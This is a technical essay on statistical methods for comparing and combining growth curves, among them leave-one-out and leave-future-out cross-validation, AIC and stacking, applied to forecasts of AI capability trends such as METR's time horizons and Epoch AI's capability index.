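Here eᵢ is the ordinary residual and hᵢ is the leverage, the amount by which the fitted value moves when measurement i moves by one unit. In the invented series of twelve points with a hidden bend, the first and last points each have a leverage of 0.29 under the line and 0.55 under the parabola. When the analyst leaves out either point, the parabola misses it by 2.2 times its ordinary residual, because no measurements constrain the curve past the neighbouring point.

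The next table repeats the earlier test of prior widths. The best-fitting curvature is again 0.3, and the remaining scatter has its expected size.

| Prior scale τ | Bayes factor for the exponential | LOO score of the parabola minus that of the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.90 | +0.20 |
| 3 | 5.3 | −0.17 |
| 30 | 53 | −0.18 |

The Bayes factor changes by a factor of 59, while the LOO scores stay nearly tied. Eleven points determine the curvature well enough that a wide prior makes little difference to the prediction of the twelfth. In Fong and Holmes's formula for the marginal likelihood, the LOO score is n times the term S(1), so it leaves out the predictions made from little or no data.

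LOO is still limited by the information in the data. If the true curvature is 0.3 and the prior is wide, the parabola scores 0.5 points higher on average, but the difference has a standard deviation of 2.0 across repetitions, and the line scores higher slightly more than half the time. If growth is exponential, the parabola still scores higher in about 15% of repetitions. More data would not reduce that share much, whereas a Bayes factor with a fixed prior converges on the exponential as data accumulate.

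### Pareto-smoothed importance sampling

Refitting a curve twelve times is easy, but refitting a large model once for every observation can take days. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) describes a way to get all the LOO terms from a single fit.

The analyst first draws a sample of parameter values θ from the posterior based on all the data, typically about 4,000 draws. To imitate a posterior that never included observation i, the analyst then gives each draw the weight

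r = 1 / p(yᵢ | θ).

Draws under which observation i has a higher likelihood get less weight, which cancels that observation's influence on the fit. The weighted average of p(yᵢ | θ) estimates p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ).

A few draws may fit the observation very poorly and receive extremely large weights. Pareto-smoothed importance sampling (PSIS) reduces these extreme weights. For each observation, the software fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard description of long tails, to the largest 20% of the weights. It then replaces those weights with the values expected at each rank under the fitted distribution. Finally, it caps every weight at S^(3/4) times the average, where S is the number of draws. With 4,000 draws, the smoothing applies to 800 weights and the cap is about 500 times the average.

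The shape k of the fitted Pareto distribution also indicates whether the result is reliable. If k is below 0.5, the raw weights have finite variance and the estimate converges quickly. If k is between 0.5 and 1, the variance is infinite but the mean exists, so convergence is slower. Above 1, the mean is infinite too. Vehtari and colleagues found good results for k up to about 0.7. Above that, they recommend refitting the model without the problematic observation, leaving out larger blocks of data, or using a model less sensitive to outliers.

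For a line or parabola with known error size, k equals the leverage. The end points of the twelve-point series therefore have a k of 0.55 under the parabola, which is acceptable, but k could easily exceed 0.7 in a shorter series. Reweighting works least well for leaving out the observations that are most informative about curvature.

In a study of radon levels in 919 Minnesota houses, exact LOO took more than 20 hours and PSIS took less than 5 seconds. With weak priors and sparse data, removing one point can leave a parameter undetermined, and neither method fixes this. For example, if the slowdown of a logistic curve appears only in the last measurement, removing that measurement can leave the curve's ceiling undetermined.

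### The standard error of a difference

To compare two curves, the analyst subtracts their LOO scores observation by observation. If dᵢ is the difference for observation i, the usual standard error of the total is

√(n × variance of the dᵢ).

Pairing the two models' scores for each observation removes the difficulty they share in predicting an unusual one. In the radon study, adding a county's soil uranium level to the model improved the score by 10.2 points, with a standard error of 5.1.

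The formula treats the n differences as independent, but any two of the fits share nearly all their data. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, studied the consequences using theory and thousands of simulated data sets of 16 to 1,024 observations. The standard error was often too small when there were few observations or when the models made similar predictions. They consider it less reliable with fewer than about 100 observations, and say that comparing similar models requires even more.

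Similar models are hard to compare because the error in the estimated difference is skewed. If growth is exponential in the twelve-point example, the line's score seldom exceeds the parabola's by more than two, but a chance bend in the data can put the parabola's score four or more above the line's. The same bend makes the parabola worse at predicting new data, so the estimated difference moves in the opposite direction from the true one. In the simplest case that Sivula and colleagues analysed, where the extra parameter has no effect, the skew persists however large the data set becomes.

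The R package loo now flags comparisons with fewer than 100 observations or a difference below 4 points, as Vehtari and Bockting (2025) explain in *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison*. They suggest doubling the standard error as a cautious rule of thumb for small data sets. One of their examples relates the energy content of milk to brain and body size in 17 primate species. The best model led the runner-up by 3.1 points with a standard error of 1.1, which implies near certainty that it predicts better. Doubling the standard error lowers the probability to 92%, and they conclude that the models do not differ in any practical or statistical sense.

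But in the best model, the 95% intervals for both effects excluded zero. Predictions include the scatter of individual observations, so comparing them can be less sensitive than examining the parameter's posterior. To judge whether a trend bends, an analyst should therefore look at the posterior for c as well as the LOO difference.

Outliers can also hide a real difference between models. Vehtari and Bockting compared two models of sleep-deprived people's reaction times. One model let the daily decline vary from person to person. With normal errors, it scored 14 points higher than the other, with a standard error of 9.7. With Student-t errors, which are less sensitive to outliers, it scored 45 points higher, with a standard error of 8.6.

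### Four trends fitted to METR's results

The best-known use of LOO on AI growth curves is Jonas Moss's 2026 reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. Moss combined METR's two stages in one Bayesian model, using Stan and METR's version 1.1 data up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

The core is an item response model:

probability of success = σ(a × (ability − difficulty)).

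Each task has its own difficulty and its own parameter a, which measures how sharply the task separates strong AI models from weak ones. Difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, plus a random amount for each task. That random amount turned out to be large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as difficult as an average task 4.7 times longer. Ability follows a trend over release dates, plus a random amount for each model. Because difficulty is linear in log time, a linear trend in ability means exponential growth in the horizon.

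*BRIDGE* (2026) fitted an item response model to several benchmarks and likewise found that difficulty rises linearly with log human time. It estimated a doubling time of about six months. If the relationship is curved instead, as Nguyen and Fithian found, part of any bend in Moss's trends could come from the conversion between ability and time.

Moss tried four trends, and calculated when each would reach a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years. The longer threshold comes from forecasts of when AI will automate coding. The table gives mean dates, with 95% intervals in brackets:

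| Trend in ability | Parameters | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | 4 | almost never | almost never |

The LOO scores of the four trends differed by at most about 6 points, and their predicted probabilities of success were equally well calibrated. The power law can bend either way, and the data favoured an upward bend, but a curve that levels off fitted about as well. (A fifth curve, with a finite-time singularity, left the singularity date almost exactly where the prior had put it.)

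The dates diverge because 125 years is about 10.6 doublings beyond one month. The linear trend doubles every 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), so it takes almost four years to complete them. The quadratic trend takes 25 months, an average of 2.4 months per doubling.

Moss warned that the intervals are too narrow because the model treats human completion times as exact. AI coding tools chose the priors, and Moss did not test others because he expected the choice to matter little with so much data. This expectation is reasonable for the LOO scores but less so for the long forecasts.

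Thomas Kwa of METR, first author of the 2025 paper, replied that results were available back to GPT-2 and that some of the curves would probably fit them badly. He guessed that the linear trend and a slightly superexponential power law would do best over the whole period. Moss then added the older models. The scores differed by only about 3 points, but the data showed a kink before Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no smooth trend captured well. Korenblit later fitted a trend with a breakpoint to the data and found only a slight preference for it over the line.

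The rest of the discussion concerned 80% horizons. Moss distinguished the "typical" horizon, for a task of average difficulty for its length, from the "marginal" horizon, for a random task of that length. Hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it, so the marginal horizon is shorter. Moss had written that METR reports something like the typical horizon and so overstates 80% horizons roughly tenfold. Kwa answered that METR's fit pools all tasks of similar length, which brings it closer to the marginal definition. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR's method measures the typical horizon. For one recent model, Moss estimated a typical horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal horizon of about 5 minutes, while METR estimated 42 minutes.

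Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar Bayesian model, and its 80% horizons were about twice METR's. He suspected that Moss's were so short because the model combined tasks people had completed under timed conditions with tasks whose human times METR had only estimated. Errors in those estimates then look like real variation in difficulty. This dispute matters less for long forecasts than the choice of curve. For an 80% horizon of 125 years, changing the definition moves the mean date by 20 months under the linear trend and 10 months under the quadratic, but switching trends moves it by about three years or more.

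### Which data to leave out

The meaning of a LOO difference depends on what the analyst leaves out. In an item response model, the natural unit to leave out is one attempt at a task, or one AI model's attempts at one task. Fifteen AI models making about eight attempts each per task produce roughly 27,000 attempts on METR's suite. A difference of 6 points looks substantial next to the software's threshold of 4, but if the unit is a single attempt, it is about 0.0002 points per attempt.

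Leaving out one attempt barely tests the growth curve. The model's other 1,800 or so attempts remain in the data and largely determine its estimated ability, whatever trend the analyst assumes. Suppose two curves disagree by 0.3 doublings about a new model's horizon, and the model's other attempts provide four times as much information about its ability as the curve does. After fitting, the disagreement shrinks to 0.06 doublings. With a typical success curve (β = 0.86), that changes the predicted chance of success on the held-out attempt by less than one percentage point. If the analyst leaves out all of the model's attempts, the disagreement remains 0.3 doublings and the prediction changes by up to 4.5 points.

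Vehtari and colleagues say that a researcher who wants to predict results for new patients should leave out all of one patient's observations together. A growth curve predicts results for new AI models, so the corresponding test leaves out all of one model's attempts together. Removing that much data usually makes importance sampling unreliable, but with so few models the analyst can refit the curve each time.

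The test then has very few independent units. Sivula and colleagues expect that when an analyst scores whole groups jointly, the reliability of the standard error depends on the number of groups, not the number of observations. With around fifteen or twenty AI models, the comparison is far below their guideline of 100, but software that counts attempts as observations would give no warning. Vehtari's *Cross-validation FAQ* calls selection by cross-validation relatively safe for a modest number of candidates if the data are plentiful for the candidates' complexity or one candidate is clearly best. The comparison of growth curves for AI horizons has few enough candidates, but its data are not plentiful in this sense and no curve is clearly best.

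Holding out one whole model at a time may still hold out too little, because another model from the same developer can show where the held-out model lies relative to the trend. For all but the newest model, leave-one-out also uses later models to predict earlier ones, so it tests how well a curve interpolates rather than how well it forecasts.

METR also had to choose what to leave out when it compared success curves in March 2026. Its tasks belong to about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks. If one task stays in the data while a near copy is held out, the prediction looks better than it should. For each AI model and each family, METR therefore fitted the success curve without any of that family's tasks, predicted the model's results on them, and scored the predictions by squared error and log score.

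A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model did best on both scores. Estimating a separate slope for each model, as METR's published method does, added more noise than information. Most of the other logistic versions, a Weibull curve and a flexible local regression did about as well.

This test cannot show whether growth is exponential or superexponential, because it does not use release dates. But its result matters for the horizon estimates that analysts fit growth curves to. METR's figures imply that with a common slope, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to about 8.4, a drop of about half a doubling. Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon at the time, so this change alone would remove some of the apparent upward bend at the end of the series.

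### AIC and a horizon relative to humans

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is a cheap approximation to LOO. For a model with d fitted parameters,

AIC = −2 ln(maximum likelihood) + 2d.

Half the difference between two models' AICs estimates the difference in their predictive scores, so an extra parameter lowers the estimated score unless it raises the log-likelihood by at least one point. For the twelve points with a hidden bend, the parabola raises it by 0.94, so the line scores 0.06 higher. With a wide prior, LOO scored the line 0.18 higher. The two methods agree in large samples under suitable conditions, but AIC uses only the best-fitting parameters and ignores the prior.

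With few observations, analysts usually add a correction of 2d(d + 1)/(n − d − 1) to the AIC, where n is the number of observations and d is the number of fitted parameters, including the unknown error size. If n = 12, a parabola (d = 4) must then improve the log-likelihood by 2.4 points instead of one to match the AIC of a line (d = 3). To express the result as shares, analysts convert each model's gap Δ from the lowest AIC into an Akaike weight, proportional to e^(−Δ/2).

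*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* used corrected AIC to compare exponential and hyperbolic growth on two definitions of the horizon:

| Horizon | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Length at which AI reliability falls to the human level | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The first row is a tie, with the AICs 0.4 apart. The second favours the hyperbola by about 99 to 1. Both rows describe the same AI models attempting the same tasks, so the difference comes from the definition of the horizon, which becomes infinite if the AI and human slopes converge.

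The author advised caution because the comparison excluded GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose measurements relied on substitutes or a different test setup, and because the weights were sensitive to which models it included. Cross-validation might have been better, but the author thought it not worth the effort with so few points. The author considered the theoretical argument about converging slopes stronger evidence than the weights. METR also doubts that its human testers had enough incentive to finish the longest tasks, which makes the testers a weak standard of comparison.

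An addendum on Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much the results depend on that standard. The human-relative horizon was 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, for Opus 4.5. The formula divides by the difference between the AI and human slopes, which had fallen from about 0.20 to 0.02, so a tiny error in either slope could change the horizon drastically. The author did not rerun the AIC comparison but expected the new result to strengthen the case for a hyperbola.

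The author also tried a hypothetical stronger human baseline, with 50% success on 16-hour tasks instead of the 22% implied by METR's data. Opus 4.5's horizon then fell to 35.9 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.4 minutes.

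## Leave-future-out cross-validation

Leave-future-out cross-validation (LFO) fits each curve to the early part of a series and scores its predictions of later measurements. This matches forecasting, where only past measurements are available. Leave-one-out cross-validation instead predicts most held-out points from measurements on both sides.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

In the earlier example of twelve quarterly measurements, the measurement error is half a doubling. If the analyst removes one of the two middle points and fits a parabola to the rest, the typical prediction error is 0.55 doublings, hardly more than the measurement error. For a new measurement one year after the last one, it is 1.26 doublings. The corresponding errors for a straight line are 0.52 and 0.65 if growth is exponential. The parabola therefore predicts nearly as well as the line in the middle of the series,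 but its error is almost twice as large a year past the end.

The scores differ even more. If growth is exponential, the unneeded curvature lowers the parabola's score by an average of 0.06 points per held-out measurement under LOO, but by 0.65 points for a forecast one year ahead, so LOO understates the penalty for flexibility about tenfold.

Persistent shocks have a similar effect even without a trend. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) simulates 2,000 points in which each value keeps 90% of the previous value's deviation from the average and adds a random shock. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 1, the typical error is 0.74 when both neighbours are known, 1 for the next value and 2.15 for the value ten steps ahead. LOO measures something close to the 0.74. The paper therefore leaves out a group of related points along with each test point, but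 its rule for matching groups to forecast lengths is valid only for this model.

### The procedure and its approximation

To run LFO on a series of N measurements, the analyst:

1. chooses a minimum training set of L measurements and a forecast length of M steps;
2. fits the curve to the first L measurements and forecasts the next M;
3. records the log of the probability density that the forecast gave to the M actual values;
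4. adds one measurement to the training set and repeats, until fewer than M remain to predict.

The total score is

ELPD_LFO = Σ ln p(yᵢ₊₁, …, yᵢ₊M | y₁, …, yᵢ), summed from i = L to N − M.

With L = 0 and M = 1, the leave-future-out score equals the log marginal likelihood. A larger L removes most of the score's sensitivity to the prior's width.

Refitting a large Bayesian model for every new measurement can be slow. *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models* (Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari, 2019) reduces the number of refits with Pareto-smoothed importance sampling, which also speeds up LOO. The analyst fits the model to the first L measurements and keeps the posterior draws. As the training set grows, each draw gets a weight equal to the probability, under that draw, of the measurements added since the last fit. Eventually a few draws carry most of the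 weight. When the Pareto k diagnostic passes 0.7, the analyst refits the model to all the measurements so far and continues from there.

The method works forward in time because a posterior based on fewer data is usually wider than the one it approximates, and so covers it. Working backward from the full series requires more refits. In simulations of 200 points with a quadratic trend, working forward required refitting the model at about 2% of the points, compared with 9% working backward.

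Bürkner and colleagues also tried the method on 98 annual measurements of the water level in Lake Huron, predicting each year from at least 20 earlier ones. Exact LFO gave a score of −93.5. The approximation gave −93.6 and needed only three refits for 78 predictions. LOO gave −88.9, overstating the model's forecasting accuracy by 4.6 points. In the simulations, LOO's bias was largest for series with a trend, the kind that growth curves describe.

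An analyst with twelve AI models and a simple curve can refit the curve every time. The approximation would be more useful for a large item response model like Moss's. But each new AI model adds hundreds of task results at once, so the weights would probably fail more often than they did for the Lake Huron data.

### Few tests, made with too little data

LFO measures the right thing, but a short series provides very little data for it. The table shows the parabola's average score minus the line's when the true curvature is 0.3, assuming flat priors and a known error size.

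| Measurements in the training set | Forecast for the next quarter | Forecast for one year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.37 | −0.96 |
| 8 | −0.20 | −0.25 |
| 10 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| 12 | +0.27 | +1.87 |

An analyst who starts with six measurements can make six one-quarter forecasts and check them all. The line's total score is higher than the parabola's by an average of 0.9 points, even though growth is accelerating. For forecasts one year ahead, only those made from six, seven and eight measurements can be checked, and the line leads by 1.8 points. With all twelve measurements, however, the parabola would on average make the better forecast at both distances. LFO underrates the parabola here because it scores forecasts made earlier, with less data, and a flexible curve gains more from additional data than a simple one. LOO has the opposite bias when growth is exponential.

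The result also depends on the minimum number of measurements required for training. With a minimum of eleven, only one test remains, and it favours the parabola by an average of 0.11 points. A high minimum leaves almost no tests, but lowering it adds tests in which the curves are poorly determined. An analyst who chooses the minimum or the forecast length after seeing the scores can often determine which curve wins.

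The tests also overlap. The three one-year forecasts use nearly the same training data, and a single unexpected result affects several of them. Bürkner and colleagues suggest calculating the standard error from only every Mth forecast, so that the forecast periods don't overlap. That would leave only one of the one-year forecasts, which is too few to calculate a standard error.

Farmer and Lafond had the same problem with thousands of overlapping forecasts of technology costs. They simulated histories for all their technologies, repeated the entire forecasting exercise on each one, and compared the real errors with the simulated ones. This accounts for the overlap but requires a model of how the shocks arise. They also varied the length of the training window and found that errors kept falling as it grew from 4 to 16 years, so discarding old data to follow the latest slope made forecasts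 worse for those technologies.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's April 2026 study is the most thorough use of this kind of test on AI progress. It compared eight curves on four metrics. The metrics were the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, and two indices that Epoch AI built with item response models, one from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML V2.

In the formulas below, y is the index score or, for METR's data, the natural logarithm of the horizon. The study's "exponential" curve for METR's data therefore represents double-exponential growth in the horizon.

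| Curve | Formula or rule |
|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | a single line or one with a breakpoint, whichever has the better BIC |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t), with c at least zero |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct², with c at least zero |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct), with c above zero |
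| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) |

None of these curves levels off, so the study can provide evidence for acceleration over steady growth, but it doesn't test the plateau that Ge and colleagues predicted.

Epoch AI prepared each dataset in four ways. The first included only models that set a record on release. The second included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The third used the best score available on each day, and the fourth used straight lines between successive records, so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

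For every combination, Epoch AI fitted the curves to an early window of data, measured the root mean square error on later data, then added one observation to the window and repeated the process. It calculated errors for the next point alone and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose the six-month error as its main score in advance, which prevented it from picking a forecast length that suited a favoured curve. Because that score includes all points within six months, its typical forecast is only about three months long.

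| Metric | End of first training window | Separate six-month periods before publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | January 2024 | 4 |
| ECI | June 2024 | 3 |
| Mathematics index | September 2024 | 3 |
| WeirdML V2 index | January 2025 | 2 |

To see how fragile the rankings were, Epoch AI reranked the curves after dropping each observation in turn or, for daily data, each consecutive tenth. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns joined the set of best performers. With 20 or fewer releases, a single influential one is enough to add a curve to the set. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test.

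The reasoning split did best across the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher than other models and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on each of these metrics, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. A single line did best on WeirdML V2. The broad conclusions held under all four ways of preparing the data.

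That is good evidence that recent progress on the first three metrics was faster than their long-run average, but weaker evidence for two straight lines over a smooth bend. The three metrics are not independent tests, because they mostly cover programming and mathematics and respond to the same new models. The split was also chosen with hindsight. Nobody fitting curves in June 2024 would have known to start a second line with OpenAI's first reasoning models that September, and cross-validation doesn't penalize a curve whose form was chosen after looking at the whole series. Epoch AI had earlier dated the acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, five months before those models appeared.

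Some later information also enters the training windows. When a window ends between two records, the daily values interpolated linearly between them depend on the second record. Because an item response model estimates all abilities and difficulties together, results from 2026 can change the estimated ability of a model from 2023. A strict test would re-estimate the index at each cutoff using only the results available by then.

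### What a Bayesian version would add

Epoch AI fitted the curves by least squares and scored only their central forecasts. A Bayesian version would score the whole predictive distribution. If a measurement taken a year after the twelve-point series ends were 1.5 doublings above the line's forecast and 1.5 below the parabola's, the squared errors would be equal. But the line's forecast had a standard deviation of 0.65 doublings and the parabola's 1.26, so the parabola would have given that measurement about 3.5 times the probability density. If both had missed by only 0.3 doublings, the line would have given the higher density, by a factor of 1.8, because its predictive distribution was narrower.

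Priors would help most in the earliest windows, where Epoch AI had as few as four or five points for some curves. Fitting a three-parameter hyperbola to five points by least squares can give absurd results, such as a singularity before the next measurement. A prior that rules out implausible growth rates would limit such failures, though the early scores would then depend partly on the prior.

A Bayesian model could also account for differences in measurement error. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the 90% interval for GPT-4's ECI score is 9.3 points wide, while the interval for OpenAI's o1 is 2.8 points wide. Least squares gives the two models equal weight. If their errors were independent, GPT-4 should have about a tenth of o1's weight. The errors aren't fully independent, though, because some of the uncertainty comes from the shared scale and affects many models together.

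Epoch AI took a step in this direction when it updated the ECI trends that month. It fitted a line rising 14 points a year to 13 record-setting reasoning models, and one rising 6 points a year to 10 earlier record-setters. The reasoning line started in September 2024 at 4.7 points above the other, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. To get a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setter, Epoch AI refitted the lines to 500 resampled versions of the index and added the scatter of individual models. For 1 January 2027, the central forecast is 170 and the interval is 166 to 176.

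GPT-6 Astra, which was not in the data, later scored 166, and the line reaches that level in late September 2026. The forecast succeeded, but the test was easy because the interval for that date runs from about 163 to 172. The interval is calculated assuming that the line stays straight, so it doesn't include uncertainty about the choice of curve.

### Longer tests on the costs of technology

Older technologies allow much longer tests. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected annual cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with records of 10 to 39 years. They used a method they call hindcasting, in which they fitted six proposed laws by least squares to all the data before each past date and compared the forecasts with what happened.

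Two of the six were Moore's law, in which cost depends on time, and Wright's law, in which cost falls as a power of cumulative production. The other four used annual production, delayed cumulative production or combinations of these variables.

Nagy and colleagues modelled the correlation among the 37,745 resulting errors for forecasts with nearby start and target dates, and let each technology have its own level and growth of error. Wright's law forecast most accurately, with Moore's law close behind. For all five laws in the final comparison, the square root of the error, measured in base-10 logs, started between 0.16 and 0.19 and rose by about 0.025 a year. That implies a typical error of roughly 10% after one year and 50% after ten. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between laws.

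The sixth law, proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, combined time and cumulative production:

log y = at + c log x + b.

The law combining a time term, a·t, with a production term, c log x, fitted past data well but made such large and erratic forecast errors that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison. As with curvature, the problem is that past data barely constrain the parameters. Production of most technologies grew exponentially, so log x was nearly a straight line in time. If g is its slope, the data determine the sum a + cg but barely constrain a and c separately. Many pairs of values fit the past equally well but give different forecasts once production grows at another rate. Another law with an extra parameter also made worse long-range forecasts, which Nagy and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

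The same regularity explains why the two leading laws nearly tied. If cost falls at rate m and production grows at rate g, Wright's law holds with an exponent of m/g, and the two laws make the same forecasts. Their forecasts would differ if production suddenly sped up, but the database had too few such cases to tell the laws apart, even with 37,745 forecast errors.

### From six months to ten years

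When a curve predicts best six months ahead, its level and slope near the end of the data are probably about right. This result is useful for planning the next few model releases. It is also evidence against forecasts that extend the old average slope, which Epoch AI's study found too low on three metrics.

A six-month test can barely detect curvature that would dominate a ten-year forecast. With a three-year window and a curvature of 0.05 doublings per year squared, the accelerating curve is only 0.16 doublings above the best-fitting straight line six months after the data end. That is a third of the measurement error in the twelve-point example. Ten years after the data end, the curve is 6.6 doublings above the line, so its forecast is nearly 100 times higher.

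The reasoning split has another weakness at ten years, because it has no rule for when the pace will next change. If changes came at random about once every three years, 85% of six-month periods would pass without one, but only 4% of ten-year periods would. On the ECI, a gain of 14 points a year instead of 6 adds 80 points over a decade, more than twice the distance from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.

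Forecasts much shorter than ten years have already failed. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* looks at tasks that models must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, its authors had predicted that the 50% horizon on such tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Later in 2026 they estimated GPT-6 Astra's horizon at 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of their tasks, but they also gave a wider range, and even its low end of 8 minutes is above the 7 minutes predicted for 2028.

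LFO cannot test a forecast longer than the record that remains after the first training window. METR's series began with a model from 2019, so it is still too short for even one ten-year test. The cost data are long enough, but mostly for technologies that improved slowly. Farmer and Lafond found that a technology's yearly noise rose with its rate of improvement, about three quarters as fast. Many of the chemicals in their data became 5–10% cheaper each year, while METR's horizons have more than tripled each year. The typical ten-year error of 50% for technology costs is therefore probably far too small for AI.

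## Combining curves by model averaging and stacking

When no test picks out one curve, a forecaster can keep several and average their predictions. If curve k gives a future measurement ỹ the predictive density p(ỹ | y, M_k), the combined forecast is

p(ỹ | y) = Σ w_k p(ỹ | y, M_k),

with weights w_k that are non-negative and sum to one. The methods below differ in how they choose the weights.

### Bayesian model averaging

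Bayesian model averaging (BMA) uses each curve's posterior probability as its weight:

w_k = p(y | M_k) p(M_k) / Σ_j p(y | M_j) p(M_j).

Here p(M_k) is the probability the forecaster gave the curve before seeing the data, and p(y | M_k) is the curve's marginal likelihood. BMA is therefore sensitive to priors, as the Bayes factor is. In the twelve-point example, widening the prior on curvature raised the exponential's weight from 47% to 98%.

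If one of the candidates produced the data and the priors are right, BMA is the best way to combine them. Statisticians call this situation M-closed. In the M-complete case, the analyst could specify a better model but uses simpler ones for convenience. In the M-open case, the truth is outside the candidate set and nobody can write it down. Forecasts of AI progress are M-open, since nobody believes that a three-parameter formula governs the work of thousands of researchers.

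BMA does not allow for this. As data accumulate, it gives all the weight to whichever candidate is closest to the truth, even if every candidate is wrong. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with measurements from a normal distribution centred on 3.4 and eight candidates centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8, all with a standard deviation of 1. Each measurement favours the candidate at 3 over the one at 4 by an average of 0.1 in log probability. After 100 measurements the typical odds are about 22,000 to 1, although a mixture of the two would predict better than either. A further problem for growth curves is that the winner is only the closest curve over the dates already observed.

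### The stacking objective

Stacking chooses the weights by how well the combined forecast predicts held-out data. It maximises

Σ ln(Σ w_k p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, M_k)),

where the outer sum runs over the measurements and the inner one over the curves. The densities are the same ones that leave-one-out cross-validation uses, so an analyst who has already computed LOO scores needs only a quick optimisation. The sum over curves is inside the logarithm, so a curve earns weight by predicting well where the others predict badly.

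Suppose a forecaster compares a straight line on the log scale with a quadratic, using twelve measurements. The line gives seven of them a density of 0.6 per doubling and the other five 0.3. The quadratic does the reverse. To keep the example simple, suppose the parameters of both curves are known in advance, so BMA and stacking use the same densities. The Bayes factor for the line is 2⁷/2⁵ = 4, and from even odds BMA gives it 80%. If w is the line's weight, stacking maximises

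7 ln(0.3 + 0.3w) + 5 ln(0.6 − 0.3w),

which peaks at w = 75%.

The forecaster now adds a power law that has almost the same shape as the quadratic and gives every measurement the same density. BMA with equal prior probabilities counts it as a third independent hypothesis. In stacking, a copy doesn't improve the combined forecast, so the two accelerating curves share the weight that the quadratic had before.

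| Candidates | Line's weight, BMA | Line's weight, stacking |
|---|---|---|
| Line and quadratic | 80% | 75% |
| Line, quadratic and near-identical power law | 67% | 75% |
| Line and five near-identical accelerating curves | 44% | 75% |
| Line and quadratic, ten times the data in the same proportions | over 99.99% | 75% |

The third row is realistic. Epoch AI's list of candidates has a single line and five smoothly accelerating curves, so equal prior probabilities on those six would put 83% on acceleration before any data. Dividing the prior probability first between families of curves, and then within each family, fixes this. If the quadratic and the power law get 25% each and the line gets 50%, BMA returns to 80%.

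Yao and colleagues tested the methods on simulated regressions with 15 predictors. When each candidate used only one predictor, so that all were wrong, stacking of predictive distributions did best at nearly every sample size. When the largest candidate was exactly right, most methods found it given enough data, but BMA did not, because its vague priors penalised the extra parameters too heavily. Yao and colleagues also warn against stacking point forecasts by squared error. In the example with eight normal distributions, that method matched the average well but produced a broad, oddly shaped forecast, since many sets of weights give the same average.

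### Pseudo-BMA and the Bayesian bootstrap

Pseudo-BMA is a cheaper alternative that replaces each marginal likelihood with the exponential of the LOO score:

w_k ∝ exp(ELPD_LOO,k).

Pseudo-BMA removes most of the dependence on wide priors but treats the LOO scores as exact. In Moss's reanalysis of METR's data, these scores differed by up to about 6 points between trends that fit almost equally well. Pseudo-BMA would turn a 6-point difference into odds of about 400 to 1.

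The pseudo-BMA+ variant uses the Bayesian bootstrap to account for uncertainty in the scores. It draws n random shares that sum to one, with every possible set equally likely. For each curve, it multiplies each measurement's log score by its share, adds the results and multiplies the sum by n, then converts the curves' totals into weights. It repeats this thousands of times and averages the weights. In the two-curve example, pseudo-BMA gives the line 80% and pseudo-BMA+ gives it 69%. Both methods still give duplicated curves extra combined weight. Yao and colleagues recommend pseudo-BMA+ mainly when computing time is short, or as a starting point for the stacking optimisation.

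### Prediction pools and forecast length

For a time series, the natural way to get held-out densities is to forecast later measurements. Geweke and Amisano (2009), in *Optimal Prediction Pools*, combined six models of daily returns on the S&P 500 share index in this way. Each model forecast the next day's return from about five years of earlier returns, for 7,324 days between 1976 and 2005. The best model's log score was 19 points higher than the runner-up's, enough for BMA to give it almost all the weight. But a pool of all six models, with weights recomputed each day from past forecasts only, scored almost 50 points higher than the best model alone.

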